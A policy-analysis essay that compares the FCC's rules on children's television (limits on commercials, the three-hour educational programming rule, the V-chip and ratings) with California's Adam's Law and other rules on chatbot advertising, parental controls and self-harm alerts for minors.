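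When a program meets the definition, every minute of it counts as commercial time. The table shows how this works for an invented half-hour weekend cartoon about a brand of toy cars, for which the limit is 5 minutes and 15 seconds.

| What the station shows | Commercial time that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cartoon, with 5 minutes of cereal commercials | 5 minutes | Lawful |
| The cartoon, with 5 minutes of commercials that include one for the toy cars | 30 minutes | **Over the limit** by 24 minutes 45 seconds |
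| The cartoon with cereal commercials, followed 20 seconds later by a commercial for the cars | 30 minutes | **Over the limit** by 24 minutes 45 seconds |
| The cartoon with cereal commercials, then a full minute of unrelated material, then a commercial for the cars | 5 minutes | Lawful |

The definition therefore in effect extends the ban on host selling. It keeps a child from confusing the commercial with the story, but it does not restrict a story that a toy company wrote to sell the toy.

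Rostron (1996) wrote in *Return to Hot Wheels* that the FCC's policy "purported to address the problem, but actually avoided facing it". The FCC had said that broader definitions raised First Amendment problems or threatened excellent programs such as *Sesame Street*. The worry was fair, since *Sesame Street* has sold many toys. In response, advocates proposed checking whether the program and the merchandise had been planned together. Andrew Schwartzman of the Media Access Project told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that his group wanted a definition that "tied the merchandising intentions to the program plans". That definition would probably have separated *Sesame Street* from *G.I. Joe*, but officials would have had to prove what a company intended. The FTC's staff had run into the same difficulty with advertisements "aimed at" young children.

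Rostron proposed that the FCC review each station's overall record when its license came up for renewal. With advice from experts on children, the agency could weigh the producer's intent, any profit-sharing with toy companies and the number of commercials. This would have addressed Congress's concerns more closely. But a station might not have learned that a cartoon was unacceptable until years after showing it.

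Companies later based cartoons on advertising characters as well as toys. Around 2010 the cable channel Nicktoons showed *Zevo-3*, whose heroes first appeared in advertising for Skechers shoes. According to REC Networks, critics told the FCC that children could not be expected to separate the characters' role in the program from their role in the advertising. Under the 1991 definition, the program was a commercial only if an advertisement for the shoes ran with it.

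### How the FCC enforces the limits

The definition is narrow, but the FCC has applied it very strictly. Broadcast Law Blog's *program length commercial* describes seven cases that the agency announced on a single day in 2010, with proposed fines of $25,000 to $70,000 a station. Many of the violations were commercials that ran 15 seconds over the limit. In one case, the FCC counted a whole *Pokémon* program as advertising because a Nintendo Game Boy commercial shown during it included, for one second, a game card with the letters "MON" on it.

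Most of what the FCC knows about violations comes from the stations, which must certify every year, and again at license renewal, that they kept to the limits. These self-reports are a weak basis for estimating how many stations comply, although those that report a few seconds' excess are presumably not hiding much. The limits also cover cable and satellite companies, for which some independent evidence exists. GAO's *Children's Television Act*, a review by Congress's audit agency, recommended that the FCC oversee these companies more closely. The FCC then checked them, found no violations and decided that it did not need to audit them every year.

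The largest recent case also involved Hot Wheels. In November and December 2018, stations across the country showed eight episodes of *Team Hot Wheels*, a cartoon about Mattel's cars, and a commercial for a Hot Wheels toy garage ran in them eleven times. Sinclair Broadcast Group distributed both the program and the commercial, and 85 of its own stations showed them. Many of the violations emerged when stations applied to renew their licenses and had to answer a question about the advertising limits. The FCC's *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation* (2022) rejected the defense that the violations were accidental and held stations responsible even if, as one said, they could not change the commercials in a program that another company supplied.

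In 2024 the FCC confirmed fines of $3,334,000 on 19 station groups, including $2,652,000 for Sinclair, or $4,000 for each affected episode on each station. Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Brendan Carr, pointed out that the cartoon and the commercial would each have been lawful alone, as TV Technology's *FCC Orders $3.3M in Fines Against 113 TV Stations* reported. He was objecting to the size of the penalty, but he described the definition accurately. In 1969 the FCC had treated part of a Hot Wheels cartoon as advertising because of the cartoon itself, whereas by 2018 it objected only to the commercial shown during the program.

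Sinclair never paid the full amount. Under the FCC's *Sinclair Broadcast Group, LLC, Applications for Renewal of License and Pending Matters* (2025), it paid $500,000 to settle this and several unrelated matters. Even if the whole sum was for the toy commercials, that is about $750 an episode, paid six and a half years after the broadcasts. Winslow notes in *Sinclair Pays $500,000 to Settle FCC Investigations* that the company did not have to admit a violation.

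### From television to online video

The FCC made some attempt to address advertising on the internet. In 2004 it decided that a children's program could display a web address only if the site had substantial noncommercial content and was not mainly intended to sell things. In 2006 it narrowed the policy's host-selling provision. These rules govern web addresses shown on television, and the limits on advertising minutes do not apply to videos that children find online.

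Ryan ToysReview, one of the most popular children's channels on YouTube by the late 2010s, showed a small boy opening toys and playing with them. It later had its own line of toys in shops. In 2019 the advocacy group Truth in Advertising complained to the FTC that the channel mixed paid promotion with ordinary videos in a way preschool children could not detect. A television station could not have let the star of a children's program sell toys during the show.

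The limits on advertising minutes probably did not drive toy advertising online. Children were watching less television, and advertisers would have followed them anyway. Whatever the cause, stations still certify their advertising minutes every year for an audience that has largely gone elsewhere.

### Selling inside a chatbot conversation

Adam's Law regulates selling to children in chatbot conversations through restrictions on targeting, a labeling duty and a rule about appeals for money.

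It bars operators from targeting advertisements at a child based on what the child does on other companies' sites and apps, or on personal information about the child from the chat. It makes an exception for "contextual" advertising, which can draw on the child's age, approximate location and device, and on any interest in goods or services that the child has expressed in the current session. The operator may not use this information to build a profile of the child.

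The exception permits almost exactly what the FCC's definition prevents. A station may not show a commercial for toy cars during a cartoon about those cars. But if a ten-year-old tells a chatbot that she loves the same cars, the operator may show her an advertisement for them during that conversation, as long as it is labeled. California's legislators were mainly protecting the child's privacy, and an advertisement that depends only on the current conversation does little harm to that. The FCC was worried that children would confuse advertising with the program, and the middle of a conversation about the product is the worst place for an advertisement if the aim is to avoid such confusion.

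A label may help older children. In 1985, Charren wanted toy-based cartoons to carry a continuous strip of text identifying them as commercials, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Show-length ads*. Many of the children watching could not read. Most minors who type to chatbots can read, so the labels in Adam's Law have a better chance of working, at least where the advertisement is a separate item on the screen.

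The law does not define advertising, however, and its rule against unlawful advertising in conversation excludes recommendations that a user "explicitly requests". If a child asks what to buy with birthday money and the chatbot names a product whose maker has paid the operator, the labeling duty should apply, but the operator could argue that the chatbot was only answering a question. The law also does not clearly cover a chatbot that plays a character from a toy line but never mentions that the toys are for sale, which would be the closest equivalent to *Team Hot Wheels* without the commercial.

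The rule on appeals for money is narrower than the ban on host selling. On television, a program's characters may not sell to the children watching, whatever form the appeal takes. Adam's Law covers only appeals that present spending as necessary to keep the relationship going. It clearly covers a companion that says it will have to leave unless the child subscribes, but it may not cover one that says it would love a new outfit, available for $4.99. A child can sue over a forbidden appeal, but a suit over financial harm requires a loss of more than $1,000, so most families would have to rely on a public prosecutor.

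A rule closer to the television rule would forbid a chatbot from promoting any product to a minor in its own voice and confine advertisements to a separate part of the screen. Investigators could check this with test accounts, without judging how the chatbot had framed each request. Legislators could also limit the number of advertisements, which Adam's Law does not do. Counting them would be easier than it was on television, because operators can automatically record every advertisement they show. Neither rule would cover a chatbot that plays a toy character, and a limit on advertisements would give companies more reason to build one.

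At least one large operator has gone further than the law requires. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it said it would not show them to users who said they were under 18 or whose age its software predicted to be under 18. Like the broadcasters' code, this policy is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it. It also depends on the software's guess about a user's age.

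Enforcement will be weakest for smaller companies. The independent audits under Adam's Law will cover its advertising rules, but operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. That exemption probably covers most companies that make only companion apps. Small chatbot operators also will not have to answer a yes-or-no question about advertising like the one every television station, whatever its size, had to answer to renew its license. The *Team Hot Wheels* violations came out largely because stations had to answer that question.

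## The duty to broadcast educational programs

The Children's Television Act of 1990 capped advertising minutes and gave stations a duty to educate children. When a station applied to renew its license, the FCC had to consider how far it had "served the educational and informational needs of children", including through programs "specifically designed" to do so. The Act set no minimum amount of educational programming. Each station decided what was educational and how much of it to show, then described its efforts to the FCC.

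Congress doubted that the market would supply these programs. As the FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) explained, advertisers pay less to reach children, who are a small audience with little to spend. Educational programs divide that audience further, because a lesson for a four-year-old is no use to a ten-year-old. A station that showed them therefore earned less than a rival that filled the same time with more profitable programs.

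### Cartoons listed as educational

In its first rules, in 1991, the FCC asked broadcasters for some full-length educational programs but set no minimum. Under these rules, a program was educational if it furthered a child's "positive development" in "any respect", including social and emotional needs, so almost any story with a moral qualified.

In 1992 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, examined license renewal applications from 58 stations in eight states, the first that had to file under the new law. *TV Stations Faulted for Dearth of Educational Fare* (Walsh, 1992) described some of the programs that stations listed as educational. A Detroit station listed an episode of *Super Mario Brothers 4* because "Yoshi learns to have more self-confidence". It also listed a *Yo Yogi!* cartoon in which a character finds he can catch a "bank-robbing cockroach more successfully by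 using his head, rather than his muscles." A New Orleans station listed reruns of the family comedy *Leave It to Beaver*. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that another broadcaster counted *G.I. Joe* because its heroes "fight against an evil that has the capabilities of mass destruction of society". Some stations had bought new educational shows, but the group complained that they aired them at 5:30 or 6 in the morning.

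The National Association of Broadcasters replied that the study covered only the law's first months. The association's lawyer said stations did not know what the FCC wanted, so they "threw everything but the kitchen sink into their renewals". This is a fair explanation of the long lists, but it is also an admission that the definition gave stations very little guidance.

Kunkel and Canepa, in *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming*, studied 48 stations that sought renewal in 1992. On average, the stations claimed about three and a half hours a week of programs specifically designed to educate children, though many of these programs were of questionable value. That average exceeds the three-hour minimum the FCC later set. If the FCC had set that minimum in 1991 without changing its definition of educational programming, many stations could have complied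 without changing their schedules.

### The three-hour rule of 1996

In 1993 the FCC first suggested how much educational programming broadcasters should air, an hour during the week and another at weekends. According to Education Week, the broadcasters' association objected that Congress had "clearly rejected the concept of quotas". A congressional committee had indeed written that it did not intend the Act to be read as "requiring or mandating a quantification standard", and in 1991 the FCC had interpreted this as ruling out a set amount. In 1996 it decided the committee had meant only that the Act did not require such a standard, not that it forbade one.

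The new rules, adopted that August, defined a "core" educational program. To qualify, a program had to:

- have children's education as a significant purpose
- last at least 30 minutes and appear every week on a regular schedule
- air between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.
- carry an on-screen or spoken label at the start
- have an educational aim and a target age group that the station had put in writing

The time limits dealt with early-morning scheduling. About a fifth of educational programs had been airing before 7 a.m. On weekdays, 1.3 million children were watching television at 6 a.m., compared with 5.1 million at 7 a.m.

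If a station averaged three hours of core programs a week over six months, FCC staff could approve that part of its license renewal. A station that fell slightly short could still qualify by showing an equal commitment through specials and short items. Any other station had to persuade the commissioners. The three hours were therefore a guideline, but few stations had reason to risk a review by the commissioners. Stations also had to write public quarterly reports explaining how each program met the definition of core programming.

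The FCC mostly avoided judging the programs itself, partly for constitutional reasons. It would ordinarily accept a station's "good faith judgment" that education was a "significant purpose" of a program, and it expected parents and local groups to object if the claim was false. It also declined to make stations use educational advisers. The FCC argued that the government may attach conditions to the free use of scarce frequencies as long as they do not depend on a program's topic or viewpoint. That argument would have been harder to make if officials had evaluated scripts. Commissioner Quello (1996) still joined the decision reluctantly. He thought three hours was reasonable but feared "a precedent for future First Amendment incursions".

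### Grading the labeled programs

The rules took effect in September 1997, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center graded the resulting programs each season. *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?* (Jordan, 2000) covered the 41 programs that ten commercial stations in Philadelphia listed as educational. Five coders watched three episodes of nearly every program. They judged whether the lesson was clear, whether it was integral to the program, whether it suited and involved the target age group, and whether children could apply it to their own lives. The coders' overall judgment counted for half of a program's score out of 8.

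The University of Illinois' *Quality, quantity lacking in children's educational TV, study says* describes a 2008 national study that Barbara Wilson and Dale Kunkel led for the advocacy group Children Now. They took the 30 educational programs that commercial stations showed most widely in 24 television markets, picked three episodes of each at random, and had trained students score them from 0 to 2 on six criteria.

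The table's data for the 1998–99 season also come from Schmitt's *The Three-Hour Rule* (1999), and its middle figure for 2007–08 comes from RBR's *Study lambastes commercial kidvid*.

| Season | Programs graded | Highly educational | Moderately | Minimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | 44 in Philadelphia | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 1999–2000 | 41 in Philadelphia | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| 2007–08 | 30 nationwide | 13% | 63% | 23% |

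Youth Today summarized the 2008 study as finding that the share of highly educational programs had fallen by more than half in a decade. If the comparison is with the Annenberg figures, it is shaky, because the 2008 study used a stricter scale. A program needed 11 of 12 points (92%) to reach the top category in 2008, but only 6.66 of 8 (83%) in the Annenberg studies. The 2008 study also required a higher score to rise above the bottom category, so the weakest programs may have improved slightly even though the share in that category stayed at 23%.

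Many of the weakest programs were sports shows for teenagers, such as *NBA Inside Stuff*, whose lessons rarely went beyond working hard to make your dreams come true. A game show called *Pressure 1* asked its teenage contestants to spell "commitment". The adult coders could not work out how the clues in a Sherlock Holmes cartoon fitted together.

The Annenberg figures may overstate the programs' quality, because producers and networks chose most of the episodes. Schmitt compared submitted episodes with random recordings and found that most programs scored about the same, but the syndicated shows (those sold to stations individually) that her team had to tape scored lower than those producers sent in. On the other hand, the better programs aired more often, and Jordan estimated that only 11% of the educational programs broadcast in a typical week had little educational content.

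### More programs, or more labels

Defenders of the three-hour rule can show that it moved educational programs to better hours. Schmitt notes that stations had been airing many of them before dawn, and that after the rule more ran when children were likely to watch. One Philadelphia station moved the preschool show *Bloopy's Buddies* after realizing that a 6 a.m. broadcast did not count toward the three hours. Programs labeled educational were also much less violent than children's television in general, and some, including *Bill Nye the Science Guy*, earned top marks.

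The FCC's *Staff Reports on Children's Educational Television* (2001) found that stations were complying with the guideline. This evidence is weaker because the review relied on reports the stations wrote. It covered 130 of them, according to HispanicAd's *FCC Study* (2000).

It is harder to establish whether the rule increased the total supply. The broadcasters' association put the average at two hours a week in 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Push New Rules for Children's TV* reported that by the mid-1990s broadcasters said they already showed more than three. But a Cincinnati station had counted a Phil Donahue talk show about parents who let their teenagers have sex at home toward its total. The FCC called the studies of the period before 1996 inconclusive about the exact amount. The rule probably did raise the amount at the stations that had been showing the least, which was its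 main purpose.

Critics can point out that in 2008, 59% of stations showed only the required three hours of educational programs and 3% showed more than four. Three-quarters of stations put all of these programs on weekends, when sports often displaced them. Philadelphia's CBS station moved two of its programs 16 times each in 26 weeks, and moved one of them to 5 a.m. on Saturdays.

The labels did little to help parents. The FCC had let each station design its own, so ABC used a light bulb, NBC a bald head with glasses, and CBS the letters E/I in circles. In a national survey that Jordan cites, only 45% of parents knew the labels existed. More than half of the parents whose children regularly watched *Oprah* or *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* believed those shows carried a label. The FCC later required a standard E/I symbol on the screen throughout each program.

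### *Sesame Street* and learning

All these studies graded programs without testing the children who watched them. A clear lesson is more likely to teach something than a muddled one, but a program's grade does not show what children remember from it.

Research on public television offers some evidence that educational programs help children learn. In 1997 Education Week reported research finding that poorer children who watched programs such as *Sesame Street* did better on tests of vocabulary, math and early reading than those who did not. The researchers later traced 570 children from the original sample and found that watching an hour of *Sesame Street* a day at age five was associated with high school grades about a quarter of a point higher. Parents who turned on *Sesame Street* may also have read to their children more, so the program may not account for the whole difference. According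 to the Federal Register (2019), public broadcasters have since cited a study in which young children who used PBS KIDS programs and other materials made about a month and a half more progress in literacy than normal.

These results cannot be generalized to *NBA Inside Stuff*. A public station does not have to sell its audience to advertisers, so it can make a program that only four-year-olds will watch. In Philadelphia's commercial schedules in 1999–2000, only 7% of the educational programs were for preschoolers. In the 2008 study, a third of the commercial programs taught an academic subject, and Wilson found a much wider range of lessons on public television. The 1990 Act also created a publicly funded endowment for children's educational television, but Walsh reported that its council had only $2 million to allocate when it first met. Congress mostly relied on commercial stations, which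 had little financial reason to make educational programs well.

### Univision's settlement

The largest penalty under the educational rules arose from a Spanish-language soap opera. Univision's Cleveland station told the FCC in its public reports that it was meeting its duty by airing *Complices al Rescate*, a telenovela about 11-year-old twin girls. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2007), the United Church of Christ asked the FCC in August 2005 not to renew the station's license. An expert the church hired found that any educational content was "incidental" at best, according to Education Week's *Federal File* (2007), and the church's lawyer said the show was aimed at adults. The National Hispanic Media Coalition later made a similar complaint about two telenovelas on Univision's San Francisco station.

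By then investors had agreed to buy Univision for about $13.7 billion, and the FCC generally does not let licenses change hands while complaints are pending. Univision agreed to pay $24 million, less than 0.2% of the sale price, and accept two years of conditions. Next TV's *Univision Agrees To Pay $24M To Settle Kids TV Complaint* reported that the settlement covered 24 stations over 116 weeks. That is about $8,600 per station per week if every station was at fault in every week. Next TV's *FCC Approves Univision Sale* reported that Commissioner Michael Copps called the payment the FCC's largest fine ever.

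The complaint succeeded because the church could compare the station's description with the program itself. The pending sale also mattered a great deal, because it gave Univision much more reason to settle a petition the church had filed a year and a half earlier.

### The relaxation of 2019

In July 2019 the FCC loosened the rules. Stations still had to show 156 hours of educational programs a year, or three hours a week, to qualify for routine approval. But up to 52 of those hours could now be specials or other programs without a weekly slot, and some stations could also count items shorter than half an hour. The remaining two hours a week had to be regular programs. Core programs could start at 6 a.m. again, and stations could move some of them to secondary channels. They no longer had to provide educational programs on each extra digital channel (*Most FCC KidVid Rule Changes Become Effective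 on September 16, 2019*, 2019).

The FCC relaxed the rules mainly because children were watching much less broadcast television. Between 2000 and 2017, broadcast viewing among children aged two to 16 fell from 115 minutes a day to 37, while online viewing rose from two minutes to 123. According to NBC and CBS, 95% of the audience for educational children's programs on their stations was over 18, and about two-thirds was over 55. On average, fewer than 90 children per station watched a given program through an antenna. Chairman Ajit Pai argued that children now had "access to far more educational programming" than anyone could have imagined in 1990, as quoted in TV Technology's *FCC Changes Kidvid Rules, Giving Broadcasters Greater Flexibility*.

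The case for the 6 a.m. start was weaker. In 1996 the FCC found that fewer than 5% of children were watching at that hour on weekdays. In 2019 it cited 20.7%, but this figure appears to count every child who used a television between 6 and 7 a.m. at any point in an average week. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that early viewing quadrupled.

Jessica Rosenworcel, one of the two dissenters, wrote that the Act's values were "solid" and that the FCC "picks them apart and dismantles them", according to Common Dreams' *Weakening TV Programming Rules, GOP-Controlled FCC Throws Kids Under Bus* (2019). The other, Geoffrey Starks, said the FCC was acting with "little understanding of the impact" and would leave the most vulnerable children worse off, as Next TV's *FCC Gives Broadcasters More KidVid Flexibility* reported. The FCC's own figures partly support him, since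 more than 16 million households relied on an antenna and 41% of those, about 6.6 million, had no streaming service. But if so few children were watching the old schedule, even in those homes, keeping it would have done little for them. Funding public television's children's programs would probably have helped more, since a growing number of low-income families were watching them.

### When companies describe their own compliance

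The 1991 rules defined educational programming so loosely that even when a broadcaster stretched the definition to include *G.I. Joe*, the FCC would have had trouble showing a violation. In 1996 the FCC required a minimum amount of educational programming and added conditions that anyone could check against a television schedule. Stations mostly met these requirements. But they still decided for themselves whether a program had a real educational purpose, and around a fifth of the programs continued to fall short on that point.

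The count of educational hours depended on the definition of an educational program, since stations in 1992 could already claim more than three hours. Both the count and the definition depended on outsiders who could watch the programs. The Annenberg coders could tape a broadcast and compare it with the station's stated aim, and the church did much the same with Univision.

The chatbot laws also rely heavily on companies to report on themselves, through risk assessments and published protocols, with outside audits in some cases. A duty to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from telling a child that it is conscious is about as open to interpretation as "positive development" was. Regulators could make the duty more precise by specifying test conversations and a maximum failure rate. Outside researchers would need permission to run the same tests, since children's own conversations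 are private.

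## Ratings, parental controls and industry codes

Regulators also tried to protect children without setting rules for the programs themselves. They could give parents a tool to block programs they disliked, or let companies agree on their own standards.

### How the V-chip and the ratings worked

The V-chip is a circuit in a television set that blocks programs based on their ratings. Congress required it in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more has had to contain one since January 2000. According to *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (Figliola, 2007), the broadcaster or cable company sends a code for the program's rating along with the picture. A parent enters a password with the remote control and chooses which ratings to block. The chip reads each program's code and blocks the program if it has one of those ratings.

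In 1996 television had no ratings for the chip to read. According to Radio & Television Business Report's *FCC wants input on TV Parental Guidelines, age ratings* (2026), Congress told the industry that it could write its own system or the FCC could set one up. The threat was weaker than it sounds, because the FCC could not have made anyone adopt its version. Broadcasters feared that blocking would reduce their audiences and advertising revenue, but their executives agreed to write ratings after meeting President Clinton in February of that year.

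A group led by Jack Valenti, the film industry's chief lobbyist, proposed six ratings that December, from TV-Y for all children to TV-M for adults. Critics objected that age ratings did not tell parents what a program contained. *Ratings for Television Programs* describes six national surveys from this period. In five, between 62% and 80% of parents preferred ratings that described content. In the sixth, which Valenti's group commissioned and released on the day it introduced its system, 54% favored age ratings.

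Most of the industry gave in in July 1997 and added letters for violence (V), sex (S), coarse language (L), suggestive dialogue (D) and, in children's programs, fantasy violence (FV). NBC and Black Entertainment Television kept using only the age ratings. News and sports carried no ratings, so the V-chip could not block them.

The content letters gave parents the information they had asked for, but few learned what they meant. In *Parents and the V-Chip, 2001* (2001), a survey of 800 parents by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organization, 55% said the letters were the most useful part of a rating and 18% chose the age-based ratings. Yet only 5% could explain D (suggestive dialogue), while 74% could explain TV-PG. In the foundation's 2004 survey, 8% of parents with young children thought FV (fantasy violence) stood for "family viewing", according to the Congressional Research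 Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (2011).

### Why most families left it off

In 2001, 40% of parents owned a television with a V-chip, but only 7% of all parents had ever used one. Among the owners, 53% did not know they had the chip, 30% knew but had not used it, and 17% had used it to block programs.

By 2004 the share of all parents who had used the V-chip had risen to 15%, mostly because people had replaced their televisions. Judging from the surveys, the share of parents who knew they had a V-chip almost doubled, from 19% to 36%, while use among those parents rose only from 36% to 42%. In Kaiser's last survey, reported in Fox News' *Most parents are critical of media violence and sex*, about four in ten owners of V-chip televisions knew about the chip and nearly half of those had used it. Just under a fifth of owners had therefore used it, hardly more than in 2001.

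Victoria Rideout, who directed the foundation's media research, told the Los Angeles Times (2001) why so few parents had heard of it: "no one stands to profit from it and from marketing it."

*Parents’ Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children’s Television Use* (Jordan and Woodard, 2003) reports an experiment that came closer than surveys can to showing what parents would do if they all had the chip and knew about it. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center gave new sets with V-chips to 110 Philadelphia-area families with children aged seven to ten and followed them for a year. They showed 58 of the mothers how to program the chip and explained what the ratings meant, and showed the other 52 the set's features in general. The researchers hid the study's purpose, and only 11% of parents guessed it.

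After a year, nine of the 110 families (8%) had the chip switched on. Another 14 had got it working and then turned it off, and ten had tried and failed. The remaining 77 families (70%) never tried.

The television's design explains much of this. Parents had to work through at least five menus, which disappeared if parents took too long, and then lock their choices with a password. Several families missed that last step and blocked nothing without realizing it. More than a third of families said their set could not block programs by rating, although the researchers had told them it could. Training helped more families try the chip (36%, compared with 23% of the untrained families), but after a year only 10% of the trained families and 6% of the others were using it.

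The researchers then went to 28 families' homes, programmed the chip as the parents wished and asked them to leave it on for a month. The mothers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10. Sixteen said they were very likely to keep using it, and only two said not at all likely. This is the best evidence that being off by default reduced the V-chip's use, though the sample was small and the families had agreed to take part. It is weaker evidence that a better default would have protected children. Most of the mothers blocked only programs rated TV-14 or TV-MA (the later name for TV-M), so their children's viewing hardly changed, and the average family had four televisions.

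Parents seldom blamed the V-chip's menus for their not using it. Among those in the 2001 survey who knew about the chip and had never programmed it, 51% said an adult was usually nearby when the children watched, 25% said they trusted their children, and 7% said programming seemed too time-consuming. The survey put this question to only 92 parents, and people may find it easier to tell a pollster that they supervise their children than that they cannot program the chip. Still, a parent who is in the room does not need a V-chip, and Technology Liberation Front's *Distorting numbers in the debate over parental controls* (2007) argued fairly that low use did not prove failure, since many families preferred household rules to technical controls.

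The FCC was less forgiving. In 2007 it called the chip "of limited effectiveness" in protecting children from violent programs.

### Codes the industry wrote for itself

A voluntary code works only if most competitors follow it, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. The broadcasters' code ended in 1982 because of those limits.

Government encouragement of voluntary codes creates a different legal problem. In 1974 and 1975, as Congress complained about violence on television, the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, pressed the three networks to keep the early evening suitable for families. The broadcasters' association then added a "family viewing" policy to its code, covering 7 to 9 p.m. in most of the country. Writers and producers sued, and in 1976 a federal judge in Los Angeles, Warren Ferguson, held that the FCC had violated the First Amendment by privately pressuring broadcasters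 into a policy it had never publicly adopted. An appeals court set the decision aside in 1979, ruling that the FCC should have considered the complaint first, and in 1983 the FCC cleared itself. The case left no firm precedent, but it shows why officials need to be careful how they ask an industry for a voluntary code.

The Children's Advertising Review Unit has lasted much longer. The advertising industry set it up in 1974 under threat of regulation. Its staff review advertisements aimed at children and ask companies to change those that break its guidelines. They cannot fine a company that refuses, but they can refer it to the FTC. The unit judges advertisements one at a time and does not limit how many a company may run, which has probably helped it avoid the broadcasters' antitrust trouble. BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that now runs the unit, has an affiliated center with a project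 on chatbots. *AI Chatbot Companions*, by the project's leader, Protzmann, predicts that companies will feel growing pressure to adopt uniform national standards as state laws diverge.

Companies may fight a voluntary code as hard as a binding rule if the government writes it, as the food industry did in 2011. Congress had asked four federal agencies in 2009 to recommend nutrition standards for food marketed to children. The agencies' draft had no legal force, but food and media companies argued that they could not safely ignore guidelines from agencies with power over them. That December, Congress barred the agencies from finishing the guidelines until they had analyzed the costs and benefits, and the agencies never finished them. Meanwhile, the largest food companies had announced their own, less demanding nutrition standards.

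The television ratings are also still in use, but in April 2026 the FCC (2026) opened a review of them and of the board that oversees them. The board's chairman is always the head of one of three industry associations. According to TheWrap's *FCC Launches Review Into TV Parental Guidelines*, the agency asked whether the board was balanced and whether parents should be told about transgender and nonbinary themes. Senator Markey (2026), who had backed the V-chip as a congressman, replied in a letter that the 1996 law gave the FCC no authority to rate programs by their political content. The industry called its ratings "well understood" in a filing quoted by TV Tech's *NAB, MPA and NCTA Defend Current TV Ratings System* (2026), but that seems to conflict with what parents told Kaiser.

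### The controls that chatbot companies offer

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, soon after Adam Raine's family sued the company. A parent can link an account to a teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, turn off features such as memory and voice, and receive an alert if the company detects signs of acute distress. The teenager must agree to the link and can end it later, but the parent is then notified. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggested that companies were taking such steps partly to ward off federal regulation.

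Other companies have gone further by shutting minors out. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported early in 2026 that Meta and Character.AI had barred minors from their chatbots, though Meta's restriction applies to its AI characters and a parent can lift it. Google, by contrast, announced in 2025 that children under 13 could use its Gemini chatbot through Family Link, a service for managing children's accounts. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, criticized the decision.

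The companies have published little about how many families use these controls. Few families use similar controls on Snapchat. Evan Spiegel, who runs its parent company, told a Senate committee in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's, or about 2% of its roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States. More families might link chatbot accounts, because parents may worry more about a chatbot than about messages to school friends, but the parent and the teenager would still both have to take part.

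### Settings that start locked

Adam's Law reverses the default of the V-chip, which blocked nothing until a parent turned it on. From July 2027, a child's account must start with protective settings for time, memory and notifications, and only a parent can change them. If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay locked. Parents who link an account can also block all access for a child under 16.

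The law also deals with the V-chip's other problems. Operators must promote the controls with reminders and tutorials, so publicity no longer depends on someone finding it profitable. By 2028, and every two years after that, they must test with real parents and children whether people can find and use the safety features. Television makers never had to run such tests, which would probably have quickly exposed the problem of the five menus.

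The CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress, would require parents to act before a child could use a chatbot. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) described its "family accounts", through which parents would control children's use. Protzmann adds that the accounts would be for children under 13, and that older teenagers would need a parent's verified consent.

| Measure | If the parent does nothing | What the parent can do |
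|---|---|---|
| V-chip | The child can watch everything | Block programs by rating |
| OpenAI's controls | The teenager keeps the company's usual settings for minors | Add restrictions and receive alerts |
| Adam's Law | The child can use the chatbot with the protective settings locked | Loosen the settings, or shut out a child under 16 |
| CHATBOT Act (proposed) | The child cannot use the chatbot | Allow use and set limits |

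A teenager whose parents never link an account therefore keeps the limits under Adam's Law, and the rules on what the chatbot may say still apply. But the parents of a 16-year-old like Adam Raine could still learn of a crisis too late. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. With no linked account, only the crisis line is left. The law otherwise requires the operator to contact a parent only once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, and then only "if practicable".

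Even a linked parent may hear nothing, because an operator can comply by providing only the crisis line. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the stricter June draft would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the account showed a substantial risk of harm. Leaving operators some discretion is reasonable, since a teenager who expects a report home may stop confiding in anyone. But the children with no linked parent probably include many from the least attentive families, and the law relies on those children to call the crisis line themselves when they are in crisis.

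The law also does not specify how an operator should check that a "parent" is one. A 15-year-old with a second email address could open a parent account, link it and remove the limits. A prosecutor could argue that the operator had then let a child change settings reserved for parents. A stricter check would mean collecting identity documents or other personal data from parents.

Locked settings also change what teenagers want from their parents. A child who wanted to watch more television benefited when parents left the V-chip unprogrammed, but under Adam's Law a child who wants more time has to persuade a parent to link an account, or pretend to be a parent. More families may link accounts than ever programmed a V-chip, which would allow alerts to reach more parents. But many may link accounts only to loosen the settings after an argument. California could learn more from the number of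 linked parents who relaxed the limits than from the number who linked accounts, but the law does not require operators to publish either figure.

### Who writes the chatbot laws

The television industry wrote its own ratings under pressure from Congress. Chatbot companies have had a hand in statutes as well as voluntary standards.

In 2025 California legislators considered SB 243 alongside a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the lobbying frenzy over California’s AI companion bills* reported that children's safety advocates mostly supported AB 1064. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 243. Early in 2026 Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure to regulate chatbots.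 A coalition of child safety and civil society groups criticized the measure's content and the decision to bypass the legislature, and its sponsors dropped it.

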